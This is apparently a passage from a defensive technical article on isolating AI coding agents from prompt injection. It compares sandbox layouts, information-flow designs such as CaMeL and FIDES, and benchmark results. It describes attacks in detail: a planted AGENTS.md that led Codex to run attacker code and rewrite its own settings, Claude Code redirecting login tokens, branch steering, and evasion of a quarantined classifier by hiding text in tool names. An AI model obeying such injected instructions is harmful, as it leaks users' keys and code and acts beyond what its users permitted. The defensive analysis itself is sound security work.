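OpenAI has a reasonable case for a lower rating if a user must deliberately grant access to Docker. But Lisichkin enabled only network access in his demonstration, and a developer might do that just to install a library. OpenAI described its current permissions model in its reply, and that model may be newer than the version Lisichkin tested. Either way, developers should not have to work out that a network setting also determines whether the agent can control Docker.

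The simplest defence is to block local services by default. AI-Jail now does this for Docker, and users who turn access on see an explicit warning. Blocking Docker doesn't work for a project whose tests start their own containers, because the agent needs a Docker service to run them. The sandbox can instead have its own. Anthropic notes that each microVM in Docker Sandboxes runs a separate Docker service, so an agent that takes over the service controls only the containers inside that microVM. An ordinary container offers no such protection if the developer connects it to the host's Docker socket.

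Some database systems let an administrator read files or start programs on the machine where the database runs. If the database in the running example is on the host, the agent should log in with an account that can do neither.

### What survives until the next session

Some files an agent writes take effect only when the agent next starts. They may contain text that the model reads or settings that the harness applies.

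Besides the memory files described earlier, Anthropic lists instruction files, shared project folders and the folders where scheduled agents keep their state as places where text can persist. It compares an injection in one of these to a foothold that an intruder leaves on a hacked computer, and expects that vendors will increasingly need classifiers to check such files at the start of a session. The model may ignore the planted text in one session, but the attack has another chance to work in every later session, often with a different task and different access, so a low success rate per session offers less protection than it seems to.

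Settings are more dangerous because the harness applies them whatever the model decides. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to Claude Code's configuration can add hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run without a sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can't block writes to the whole configuration folder because Claude Code has to write there during normal use, so the developer has to allow writes to the folder and then deny them for the files that Claude Code loads as configuration.

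A changed setting can also redirect the agent's traffic. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two unrelated settings files that sent Claude Code's requests through little-known outside services instead of directly to Anthropic. These services may have been resellers of cheap model access. Whoever runs such a service can read the prompts and source code that pass through it, and a malicious operator could send back harmful code for the agent to add to the project.

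### The Forever Security test

An October 2026 test by Forever Security showed that agents readily follow a planted instruction file. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Forever found the file on a customer's computer, where Forever's software had stopped an agent from installing a malicious package. The file was an AGENTS.md, a text file that developers use to give coding agents standing instructions for a project. Websites can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

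When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of the tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. Codex also changed its own computer-wide settings, so every later session ran the attacker's command in whatever project the user opened. The attack works only in folders Codex trusts, because it ignores these files elsewhere, and it trusts Downloads only if the user has worked there before.

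The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code, instructing it to change a setting so that its requests, including the user's login token, would go to a server an attacker controlled. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve such a change. Claude followed the instruction about half the time. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the two figures measure different attacks, so they don't show exactly how much safer one product is than the other.

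Both rates are far above the roughly 0.1% that Anthropic reported for single injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.7, probably because models are supposed to follow instruction files, just as they are supposed to follow skills. A sandbox that made the agent's settings read-only would keep the attack from spreading to later sessions through those settings, but it would not stop the model from obeying the file.

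NVIDIA recommends endpoint security tools to protect AGENTS.md files from tampering and watch for unexpected changes. This works best for a project's established instruction file, because a new file in the Downloads folder has no approved version to compare it with.

### Protected paths

Anthropic's sandbox runtime automatically blocks writes to several of these files at the top level of the project: Git's hooks and settings, the list of MCP servers, the folders that define Claude Code's custom commands and subagents, and shell start-up files. Users can allow changes to the Git settings. If one rule allows a write and another denies it, the runtime blocks the write.

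On macOS, these rules also cover files created during a session, but on Linux they cover only what the runtime lists at launch. That list reliably includes the top level of the project, and a shallow search adds some existing nested repositories.

Suppose the agent in the running example downloads a copy of a library into the project folder to investigate the failing test. On Linux, but not on macOS, the agent could add a Git hook to that copy, and the hook might run on the host when the developer later used Git inside the library's folder. Linux users therefore need to review new files after an unattended run, and Anthropic advises all users to check the paths they left writable.

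No built-in list can cover every program a developer has installed. The developer should compare the list with the tools that open the project on the host, and add any missing files that control what those tools do.

### Keeping the agent's files off the host

A disposable workspace avoids much of this risk by giving the agent a copy of the project. The agent edits and tests the copy inside a virtual machine or container, and the developer takes out only the intended change. Deleting the environment then removes any altered Git hooks, modified Python interpreter or planted memory files. A sandbox with write access to the original project folder lacks this protection, however strong its kernel isolation, because every file the agent writes there appears on the host immediately.

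The drawback is that useful files disappear too. The agent has to reinstall the project's libraries for each task, and it loses legitimate notes from earlier sessions unless the developer checks them and copies them out. Someone also still has to review the intended change before it reaches the host.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that organisations define which files for agents a repository may contain, and check them automatically before anyone merges them. Automated checks help because these files are easy to overlook among ordinary code changes. But conventional scanners look for known malicious code and often miss harmful instructions written in plain English. The researchers found a skill file with instructions for agents to send out users' keys, which had gone undetected for nearly two months. They promote Google's own AI-based scanner as the remedy, but it can make mistakes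 like any other classifier.

Review has two other gaps when the agent works directly in the shared folder. Developers usually review Git's list of changes, which leaves out Git's own hooks and settings and any files the project tells Git to ignore, often including Python environments. The review may also come too late, since Cursor ran the planted hook as soon as the agent's turn ended. Taking only a patch from a disposable copy closes both gaps, because the patch contains only changes that Git lists, and nothing reaches the host until the developer applies it.

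Developers who can't work this way can use monitoring software of the kind Pillar sells to record when a program on the host runs something the agent wrote. After an attack, the record can show them which keys to replace. Monitoring is less likely to prevent the keys from being stolen because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a program on the host may pick up the file microseconds after the agent writes it.

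## Can untrusted data be kept from steering the agent's actions?

Suppose the agent works on a copy of the project in a microVM, the cloud key stays on the host, and the network filter permits little besides the model provider and the issue tracker. The hostile issue can still do harm through the access the agent needs for its job. The tracker token lets the agent write comments, so an injected instruction could make it post private source code or assure other users that a vulnerable release is safe. The agent is also allowed to edit the project's code, so it could replace the signing key, as in the attack that Bouras and colleagues describe. Neither the kernel nor a proxy would block these actions, because the developer permitted each of them.

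A classifier might catch some attacks, but only if it recognises hostile text or a harmful action. Several research designs instead restrict what untrusted text can influence, on the assumption that a model may obey anything it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states a strict form of this principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

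### A planner that never reads the issue

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores the results in named variables, and the privileged model works only with the names. To summarise an email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the message into one variable, store the quarantined model's summary in another, and display that summary to the user.

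Willison makes one exception for answers, such as "bug" or "feature request", that the controller can check against a fixed list. The quarantined model may send these to the privileged model because an answer from that list can't carry an instruction.

This division protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to them. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a counterexample in 2025, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts that it reveals a flaw in the earlier proposal. In it, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to extract the address and send the document. But when the quarantined model reads the notes, an instruction hidden in them can make it return the attacker's address instead.

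### CaMeL, line by line

The DeepMind researchers' own design, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

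Suppose the developer asks the agent to set the login token lifetime to the number of days given in issue 214, run the login test, and post an explanation on the issue. CaMeL might produce the following program, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model.

```
1  issue = read_issue(214)
2  days  = ask_reader("How many days should a token last?", issue, format=Number)
3  code  = read_file("login.py")
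4  patch = ask_reader("Make tokens last this many days", code, days)
5  save_file("login.py", patch)
6  run_test("test_login")
7  note  = ask_reader("Explain this change", patch)
8  post_comment(214, note)
```

| Line | Label or policy | What the hostile issue can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger wrote the text, and anyone may read it | Nothing, because the planner has already finished and never sees the text |
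| 2 | The number comes from the issue | Supply a false number |
| 3 | The code comes from the project, and only the team may read it | Nothing |
| 4 | The patch depends on the issue and the project, and only the team may read it | Affect the patch through the number alone |
| 5 | The policy asks the developer to approve edits that depend on outsiders | Get a wrong lifetime into the code, if the developer approves |
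| 6 | The interpreter can't follow what the test does while it runs | Nothing beyond the effects of the wrong lifetime |
| 7–8 | The explanation depends on private code, and the tracker is public | Nothing, because the interpreter blocks the comment or asks the developer |

The instruction to steal the cloud key fails at line 2. The quarantined model may try to obey it, but has no tools and can return only a number. No line of the program reads credentials, and nothing in the issue can add a line that does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result in a formal model of dual-model agents with a fixed plan, where an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

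The same paper describes a plan similar to lines 7 and 8. Without labels, a prompt injection can make the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. CaMeL's labels prevent this, but they also block an honest explanation of the patch unless the developer approves it, because that explanation depends on private code too.

An attacker can still put false data in an expected field. If the issue gives the token lifetime as 3,650 days, the number is valid and the login test may still pass, but anyone who steals a token can use it for ten years. A narrower format, such as a number from 1 to 90, would prevent this, but someone has to think of it. If line 2 accepted free text, the hostile instruction could reach the model that writes the patch and cause it to add a back door. The label would show that the patch depended on an outsider's text, but the developer would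 still have to find the back door.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) examines four properties that an agent's defences should enforce and credits CaMeL with fully enforcing two of them: untrusted data can't change the program's steps, and policies control which data reaches each tool. CaMeL's designers acknowledge the burden of writing and maintaining those policies, as well as the risk of approval fatigue.

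### How FIDES combines labels

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique that tracks data through every computation. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design called FIDES that applies it to an agent which chooses one step at a time. Each value has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a set *S* of permitted readers. When the agent combines two values, the result is untrusted if either part was, and only people allowed to read both parts may read it:

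(*i*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *S*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂), where T ⊔ U = U

In the running example, the issue has the label (U, everyone) and the source code has the label (T, team). Anything that depends on both has the label (U, team).

FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call. A call with consequences may run only if it is trusted. Data may be sent through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. The second rule blocks a public comment containing private code, even if the developer's own request led to it. Designers can relax the first rule for individual arguments. For instance, a message tool might require a trusted recipient but accept text from a web page.

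FIDES puts a tool result in a variable whenever the result's label is stricter than the context's, and shows the model only the variable's name. If the model read every result directly, its context would become untrusted as soon as it opened the issue, and the first rule would stop most of its later work. The model can still open the variable, but the context then takes on the stricter label.

FIDES also lets the planner ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed form. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. For example, the agent could learn whether the issue reports a crash and choose its next step based on the answer, without the planner reading the issue.

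### What labels can miss

An agent can reveal private data through its choice of action. Suppose a plan posts one of two fixed messages, depending on a private value. Neither message contains the value, so labels that track only data flow allow both, but anyone who reads the message can work out the value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which an injected answer determines this choice and leaks one bit. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks either. Costa and colleagues accept them because preventing them would essentially forbid the agent from using any public channel after reading private data.

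Labels also have to be correct when they are first assigned. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that these systems normally trust whatever the user types. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, CaMeL's planner might have written the theft into the program itself, and only a policy on who may read the credentials could have stopped it. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A developer's project folder is also hard to label correctly, because it often mixes the team's own files with code from outside contributors.

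### Early results on AgentDojo

Researchers first tested these designs on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and workplace chat on Slack. Costa and colleagues paired its 97 user tasks with 36 injection tasks, each giving the attacker a goal such as sending money or leaking a message.

Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. No attack succeeded using the kind of injection CaMeL was designed to stop. The agent with CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the one without it.

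FIDES reduced task completion more. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies enabled. When there was no attack, the average share of tasks completed across the four environments fell from 84% to 50%. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policies completed only 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss, and using the stronger o1 model recovered more.

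The zero was measured under favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but an operator has to assign labels without knowing where an attack will appear. The benchmark also suited designs that plan ahead, because by one later count only six of its 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after reading something.

### The 2026 benchmarks

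That count comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. The agent also has to follow some harmless instructions from outside, such as a web page's request to log in before checkout. The benchmark has 560 attack cases and covers shopping, daily life and managing GitHub repositories. The table gives the results for GPT-4o with no defence and with each of three defences that constrain its actions. Progent limits which tools the agent may call and adjusts the limits as the agent works. DRIFT makes a plan first but can approve departures from it.

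| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models tested, so its perfect security score means little here. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to its fixed program. They chose tasks that such a program handles badly, while AgentDojo mostly contains tasks that it handles well. Ordinary work probably lies in between. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the tasks and let 9.0% of attacks succeed. That is a better balance than CaMeL's for low-stakes work, but a poor one for an agent with access to something valuable.

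AgentDyn's attacks are fixed in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that changed over six rounds. A language model rewrote the attacks, guided only by how often each version succeeded. Against GPT-4o-mini without a defence, 52.4% of these attacks worked. A classifier that had blocked every fixed attack let through 28.0%, and Progent let through 7.7%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

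Narisetty and colleagues warned that defences outside the model could fail once attackers adapted to them, as most of the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues did. The *AutoDojo* results are some evidence against that, although its attacker had a small budget and had no information about which defence it faced. Narisetty and colleagues' own trial also provides some evidence against it, because a hand-written adaptive attack on a small model protected by Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than the benchmark's standard attacks.

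Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, which accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. It lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points and kept attack success at or below 11% in every category of task. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Can this work for an agent with a shell?

The request in the CaMeL example named the file, the test and the fact to look up. Developers more often write "fix the failing test" and leave the agent to find the cause. The agent runs the test, reads the error, opens the file named in the error and tries a change. Each step depends on the output of the previous one, which CaMeL's planner is not allowed to read.

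Labels also work poorly for shell commands. FIDES labels a tool's result by combining the labels of everything the tool might have read. If a tool fetches one issue, its result gets that issue's label. But a shell command might have read any file it could reach, so the safe label for its output is untrusted and readable only by the developer. If the agent reads that output, the rules block every public comment and most other actions with consequences. A sandbox helps because a command in a microVM without the cloud key can't have read the key, so its output can safely have a less restrictive label.

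*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of CaMeL's designers, argues that a planner can write alternative courses of action in advance. The paper applies CaMeL to agents that click through graphical interfaces. Before the agent sees the screen, the planner writes a program with branches for what the screen might show, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model then identifies which case applies. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

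Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. This leaves the agent vulnerable to what they call branch steering, in which false data makes it take a harmful branch of its own plan. An advertisement might imitate a cookie notice so that the agent clicks it and opens the attacker's site. They didn't test agents with a shell, but shell commands raise a similar problem, because the text of a command doesn't determine what it will do.

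FIDES is more flexible because its planner can make restricted queries during a task. For example, a query could classify an error as a missing library, a wrong value or a timeout, and the planner could use the result to choose the next step. This works for common errors, but a developer is more likely to need help with an unusual one that isn't on the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead. In their safest design for a coding agent, a quarantined model reads outside code and documentation and returns only a formal description of the functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The agent then can't read explanations or examples, and in the running example it couldn't read the bug description either.

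For the developer in the example, it makes more sense to apply these methods to only part of the job. An ordinary program can fetch the issue and give it to a debugging agent that has a sandboxed shell but no connection to the tracker. When the agent finishes, the same program posts a preset message that a fix is ready for review. An injection can't write to the tracker, but it can still corrupt the patch, so the developer has to review it.

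More specific user requests also make attacks less likely to succeed. Ma and colleagues found that with no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content determine the action. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of more specific request.

### When one agent reads for another

Many systems divide work between a main agent and sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own contexts. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts instead of raw text. In the running example, a sub-agent without a shell could read the issue and return the name of the failing test and the expected value. It would act as the quarantined model, with the same protection and the same risk of false answers.

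The protection disappears if the sub-agent writes a free-form summary and the main agent trusts it. An injected sub-agent can pass the hostile instruction to the main agent as a recommended step in its report. Anthropic warns that treating such a report as more trustworthy than raw tool results creates a new route for injection. Willison warned similarly in 2023 about feeding one model's output into another. Under FIDES's rules, the summary would keep the issue's label because its content depends on the issue, no matter which agent wrote it.

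*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for protecting agents that use WebMCP, a draft standard through which web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. A quarantined agent inspects tool descriptions and results, then forwards any text that seems harmless to a privileged agent. Successful attacks through descriptions fell from 69 of 80 to none, and those through results from 42 of 80 to two.

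An attacker who knew the quarantined agent's instructions and could see the outcome of each attempt then got 15 of 16 attacks past it by moving the hostile text into the tool's name. This typically took one rewrite. The quarantined agent is therefore a classifier, despite its name, and the evaluation doesn't show that it enforces a firm boundary. Lee and colleagues have better evidence for another part of the system, which stops one script on a page from replacing or removing another script's tools. That part blocked all such attacks in their tests without relying on a model's judgement.

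The worm-like spread that Green describes can also happen among the agents of a single system. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an instruction's reach depends on which agents can contact each other and what memory they share. It suggests that separating memory and privileges may be more durable than filtering messages.

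Stored text also has to keep its label after its source is gone. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, a tool on one web page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer. Removing the tool when the agent moved to the next page reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instruction was still in the conversation. When the system also withdrew trust from everything the tool had returned, the rate fell to zero.

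## When is terminal-level isolation enough?

Terminal-level isolation sandboxes only an agent's shell commands and any file tools that run through the shell, which leaves some routes to the host open. Whole-process isolation closes those routes by sandboxing the harness and everything it starts, including plugins and local MCP servers. However, it can leave the agent's own credentials in the same sandbox as code that the model writes.

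### The two modes in Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent supports both modes, but by default its commands run directly on the host. For terminal-level isolation, the user selects another terminal backend, such as a Docker container, a remote machine or a cloud sandbox. Nous Research built the file tools on top of the shell, so they also work through that backend and can't reach a path it doesn't expose. Claude Code's shell sandbox, by contrast, leaves the file tools on the host.

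The user can isolate the whole agent process by running Hermes Agent's official Docker image or by putting the agent in OpenShell, an NVIDIA runtime that gives each session its own sandbox. OpenShell applies a single policy to files, network access, system calls and the choice of model provider. It supplies credentials from a separate store and keeps them off the sandbox's disk.

| Part of the agent | Terminal-level, policy of July 2026 | Terminal-level, current documentation | Whole-process |
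|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| File tools | Inside | Inside, unless a custom backend is set up wrongly | Inside |
| Code runner | On the host | Inside | Inside |
| Local MCP servers | On the host | On the host | Inside |
| Plugins and hooks | On the host, in the harness's process | On the host, in the harness's process | Inside |

The code runner matters most, because it executes whatever the model writes. The July policy describes it as an ordinary process on the host, which would let a script read the cloud key even if the shell ran in a container. But according to Nous Research's *Code Execution (Programmatic Tool Calling)*, the Docker, SSH and Modal backends run the scripts themselves, so they need Python installed. The page's introduction describes the script as running on the agent's host, which fits only the default local setting. Scripts can call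 the shell, file and web tools through the harness, but not MCP tools.

The two documents therefore conflict on whether terminal-level isolation confines the code runner. Users should check where a harmless script runs on their own version before relying on this mode.

Nous Research warns that if developers build a custom backend from a host sandbox such as bubblewrap, the file tools will bypass the sandbox unless the developers turn off one setting. Versions 0.22.5 and earlier ignore that setting.

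### Which mode Nous Research recommends

Nous Research considers terminal-level isolation appropriate when the user is worried about destructive commands or unwanted file writes but otherwise trusts the agent's operator. It recommends whole-process isolation for production systems, shared installations, and agents that read the open web, incoming email, channels with several users, or results from untrusted MCP servers.

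This rule makes sense because a model's mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, usually happen through a shell command or a file tool, while an attacker will use whichever tool works. If the database server in the running example read the cloud key under terminal-level isolation, Nous Research would not treat that as a vulnerability, because it never said that this mode would confine the server.

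Nous Research's general security page recommends a container backend for a production gateway, the part of Hermes Agent that connects it to messaging services. This provides only terminal-level isolation, whereas the policy calls for stronger isolation in that setting. The policy is the better guide because a gateway may pass on messages from many people, and its plugins and servers would still run on the host.

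Container backends also skip Hermes Agent's checks for dangerous commands. The SSH backend keeps them, probably because the remote machine may hold things the user cares about. Deny rules that users write apply on every backend. Skipping the built-in checks is reasonable in a disposable container, but if the user has mounted the real project folder, a command that deletes it will run without a prompt.

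The assumption that the operator is trusted can fail without any prompt injection. Nous Research's *Hermes Docker Setup* describes a campaign in June 2026 in which internet scanners found Hermes dashboards that required no login. The attackers ordered the agents to plant a login key as a back door. Nous Research now requires a login for any dashboard that other machines can reach. This control has to be separate because neither isolation mode restricts who can command the agent.

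### The argument for enclosing everything

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that the sandbox should exist before the agent starts. The harness, its plugins and its MCP servers then start inside it, and each sub-agent gets a sandbox with no more access than its parent's. NVIDIA objects to sandboxes that a running harness calls like any other tool, because the agent could avoid the sandbox by not calling it. It adds that modern harnesses are designed to let developers replace many parts with plugins, so a harness can't reliably enforce rules against its own modification.

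NVIDIA develops OpenShell, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Claude Code illustrates the problem. A process outside Claude Code's shell sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

Whole-process isolation also covers plugins the developer installs later, because they start inside the sandbox. Under terminal-level isolation they start on the host, and the developer gets no warning that the agent has a new way to reach the cloud key.

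### Why Anthropic and OpenAI moved the harness out

Putting everything in one sandbox protects the laptop but does little to protect the agent itself. The official Hermes container mounts a data directory that holds the agent's API keys, settings, conversations, memories and hooks. Nous Research makes the program's code read-only in this container, but the agent must be able to write to its data. If the hostile issue leads the model to run a command in the container, the command can't reach the cloud key on the host, but it can read the model's API key and perhaps the tokens for the user's messaging accounts.

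*Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) makes this objection to shared sandboxes in general. Writing for Vercel, which sells sandboxes, Ubl and Arora recommend running the harness and the model's code in separate environments.

Anthropic made this change in Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company first put the harness, the session's history and the model's workspace in one container, which made file edits simple. But an injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain the tokens stored there, and an attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower rights, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with the restricted tokens.

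In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, passing a tool name and an input and receiving text in return. A vault holds the tokens for MCP servers. When Claude calls one of those servers, a proxy fetches the right token and makes the request, so even the harness never has access to the token.

Anthropic handles Git differently, using the repository's token to copy the project into the sandbox at the start, then connecting the token to Git so that the agent can push changes without handling it. The article doesn't explain where the token is stored afterwards. If it were in the sandbox's Git settings, any program in the sandbox could read it. Wherever the token is stored, a hijacked agent could still push harmful code.

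Besides security, the change was meant to improve reliability, debugging and speed. In the old design, a session was lost if its container failed, and engineers found failures hard to investigate because the container often held the customer's data. Each session also had to wait for a container even if it never ran any code. After the change, the delay before the model's first output fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that customers can keep the execution sandbox on their own infrastructure while Anthropic runs the harness.

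OpenAI recommends the same split between harness and sandbox to developers using its agent tools. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) gives similar reasons: credentials stay away from model-generated code, a run can continue if its container is lost, and one agent can use several sandboxes. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* allows the harness to run inside the sandbox for convenience when prototyping.

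OpenAI's *Sandbox security* acknowledges that the split still leaves one key exposed. The program that runs the agent's commands needs a key to connect to OpenAI, and the model's code can read it. OpenAI limits that key to connecting environments and tells developers to keep their application's main key elsewhere.

### What Claude Cowork moved out of its virtual machine

The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. Claude worked there as an ordinary Linux user, and no outside process could exempt a command from the machine's limits. Anthropic later moved the harness onto the user's computer so Claude could still respond and help troubleshoot when the virtual machine failed to start. The code that Claude runs stayed in the virtual machine, which still limited the code's access to files and the network.

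Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal, which is fair for the model's code, the most flexible thing an attacker could use. But the harness now has the user's access to the computer, so the limits on its file tools depend on Anthropic's code being correct. For example, Anthropic mentions that if a program checks a path before following symbolic links, a link in a permitted folder can lead outside that folder.

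Moving local MCP servers to the host was a larger concession. Anthropic found them harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the machine broke the software they depended on. Servers that worked with local programs, such as databases, had to run on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats local servers like other software that users choose to install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. An unvetted server is therefore less isolated than it was in the original design. The change affects only local sessions, since Cowork's cloud sessions don't run on the user's computer.

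### What an injection reaches in each layout

Nous Research and NVIDIA advise running the harness inside a sandbox, while Anthropic and OpenAI have moved it out. Most of this apparent conflict disappears when we compare what an attacker gains in each case.

Let *A*(*c*) be everything that component *c* has permission to reach, and let *F*(*c*) be the part of it that the component's normal functions offer to the model. For a database server, *F*(*c*) might be the answers to queries, while *A*(*c*) includes every file the developer can open. Let *G* be the components that run code of the model's choosing, such as the shell, and *T* the other tools. If the model obeys an injected instruction and the tools have no exploitable flaws, the attacker reaches

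*R* = ⋃ *A*(*c*) for *c* in *G*, together with ⋃ *F*(*c*) for *c* in *T*.

Sandboxing the shell shrinks only the shell's *A*(*c*). If a code runner remains on the host, *R* still includes the developer's whole account, so the sandbox does little to limit the attacker. Putting every component in *G* inside the sandbox removes most of the danger, though a flaw in an outside tool can undo this by giving the attacker more of *A*(*c*) than the tool was meant to offer.

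The table applies this to the running example, assuming that the cloud key stays on the host and that any sandbox has a strict network filter.

| Layout | What a successful injection reaches | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the host | The cloud key, the account's other files and logins, and any internet address | Only what the developer's account can't open |
| Harness on the host, shell in a sandbox | The project, plus whatever the plugin, the database server and the tracker connection will do on request; the whole account if the code runner is outside or an outside tool has a serious flaw | The cloud key and the harness's keys, if nothing outside exposes them |
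| Everything in one sandbox | The project, the database, past conversations, the harness's keys and the servers' credentials | The cloud key and the rest of the laptop |
| Separately protected harness, sandboxed execution, brokered credentials | The project, plus whatever the tools and the broker allow during the session | The cloud key, the harness's keys and the session's log |

In every layout, the attacker can still corrupt the patch or misuse the tracker connection, because the agent needs both kinds of access.

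The second and fourth layouts both put the harness outside the execution sandbox, but they differ in what else is outside. On the laptop, the harness runs under the developer's account, loads a plugin into its own process and starts a database server with the same access. In Managed Agents, the harness runs on Anthropic's servers and reaches MCP servers through a proxy that holds the tokens. NVIDIA's objection applies much more to the laptop harness than to the Managed Agents one. Ubl and Arora's objection applies to a shared sandbox that contains secrets, and OpenShell partly addresses it by keeping credentials off the disk.

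The fourth layout is the strongest, but it is better suited to companies that build agents than to someone with a laptop. Anthropic offers developers an easier approximation, which is to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine and turn on its shell sandbox inside. The outer boundary protects the laptop from plugins and servers. The inner one can protect the harness's credentials from shell commands if the developer blocks reads of the files that contain those credentials. In an unprivileged container, the inner sandbox works only in a weaker mode.

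It is also harder for a company to make all its employees use a container than the weaker shell sandbox, which is the only form of isolation that Claude Code itself can enforce. To require a container, the company needs separate software that stops people from running Claude Code outside it.

### Conditions for isolating only the terminal

Terminal-level isolation is enough against injected instructions when four conditions hold:

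1. Every tool that runs code chosen by the model does so inside the sandbox, and no tool outside it can reach secrets on the model's behalf.
2. The developer has reviewed every plugin, hook and skill, and reviews their updates before installing them.
3. Each local MCP server either deserves the same trust as the developer's other software or has its own sandbox.
4. Programs on the host don't act on files the agent wrote until the developer has reviewed them.

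The first condition keeps everything in *G* inside the sandbox. The second and third cover code that could use its full access without the model's help or through a flaw. The fourth covers later execution, because an editor or Git hook that runs the agent's files after they are written can also execute the model's code.

The sandbox also has to exclude the secrets. Claude Code's shell sandbox allows file reads by default, and Scott Logic found that sandboxed commands also inherit the user's environment variables. The developer must block reads of secret files, remove secrets from the inherited variables, and prevent the harness from running commands outside the sandbox.

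The developer in the example could meet the third condition by confining the database server without confining the harness, because Anthropic's sandbox runtime can enclose a single MCP server as well as a whole agent. The second condition is harder to meet because a reviewer may miss a hidden function in a plugin and must review the plugin again after each update.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* suggests that real systems would often fail such a test, though the agents it covers may not be typical. Over six months, NVIDIA's red team kept finding the same four problems in the agents it assessed: missing access controls, tools that allowed arbitrary code execution, unrestricted outgoing traffic and secrets stored in plain text. A sandbox around the shell would fix only some of these problems.

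Meeting the conditions also limits the damage from a hacked or dishonest model provider. Scott Logic points out that a provider could add its own tool calls to a genuine response, and an unprotected harness would run them.

### A supervised private repository

Terminal-level isolation is a sensible choice if the developer works on a private repository where only colleagues can file issues, and stays at the keyboard while the agent runs. In this example, the developer has also read the plugin's code, gives the database server a read-only login to test data, and copies only a reviewed patch back to the host. In Hermes Agent with a Docker backend, the shell, the file tools and, according to the current documentation, the code runner all run in the container.

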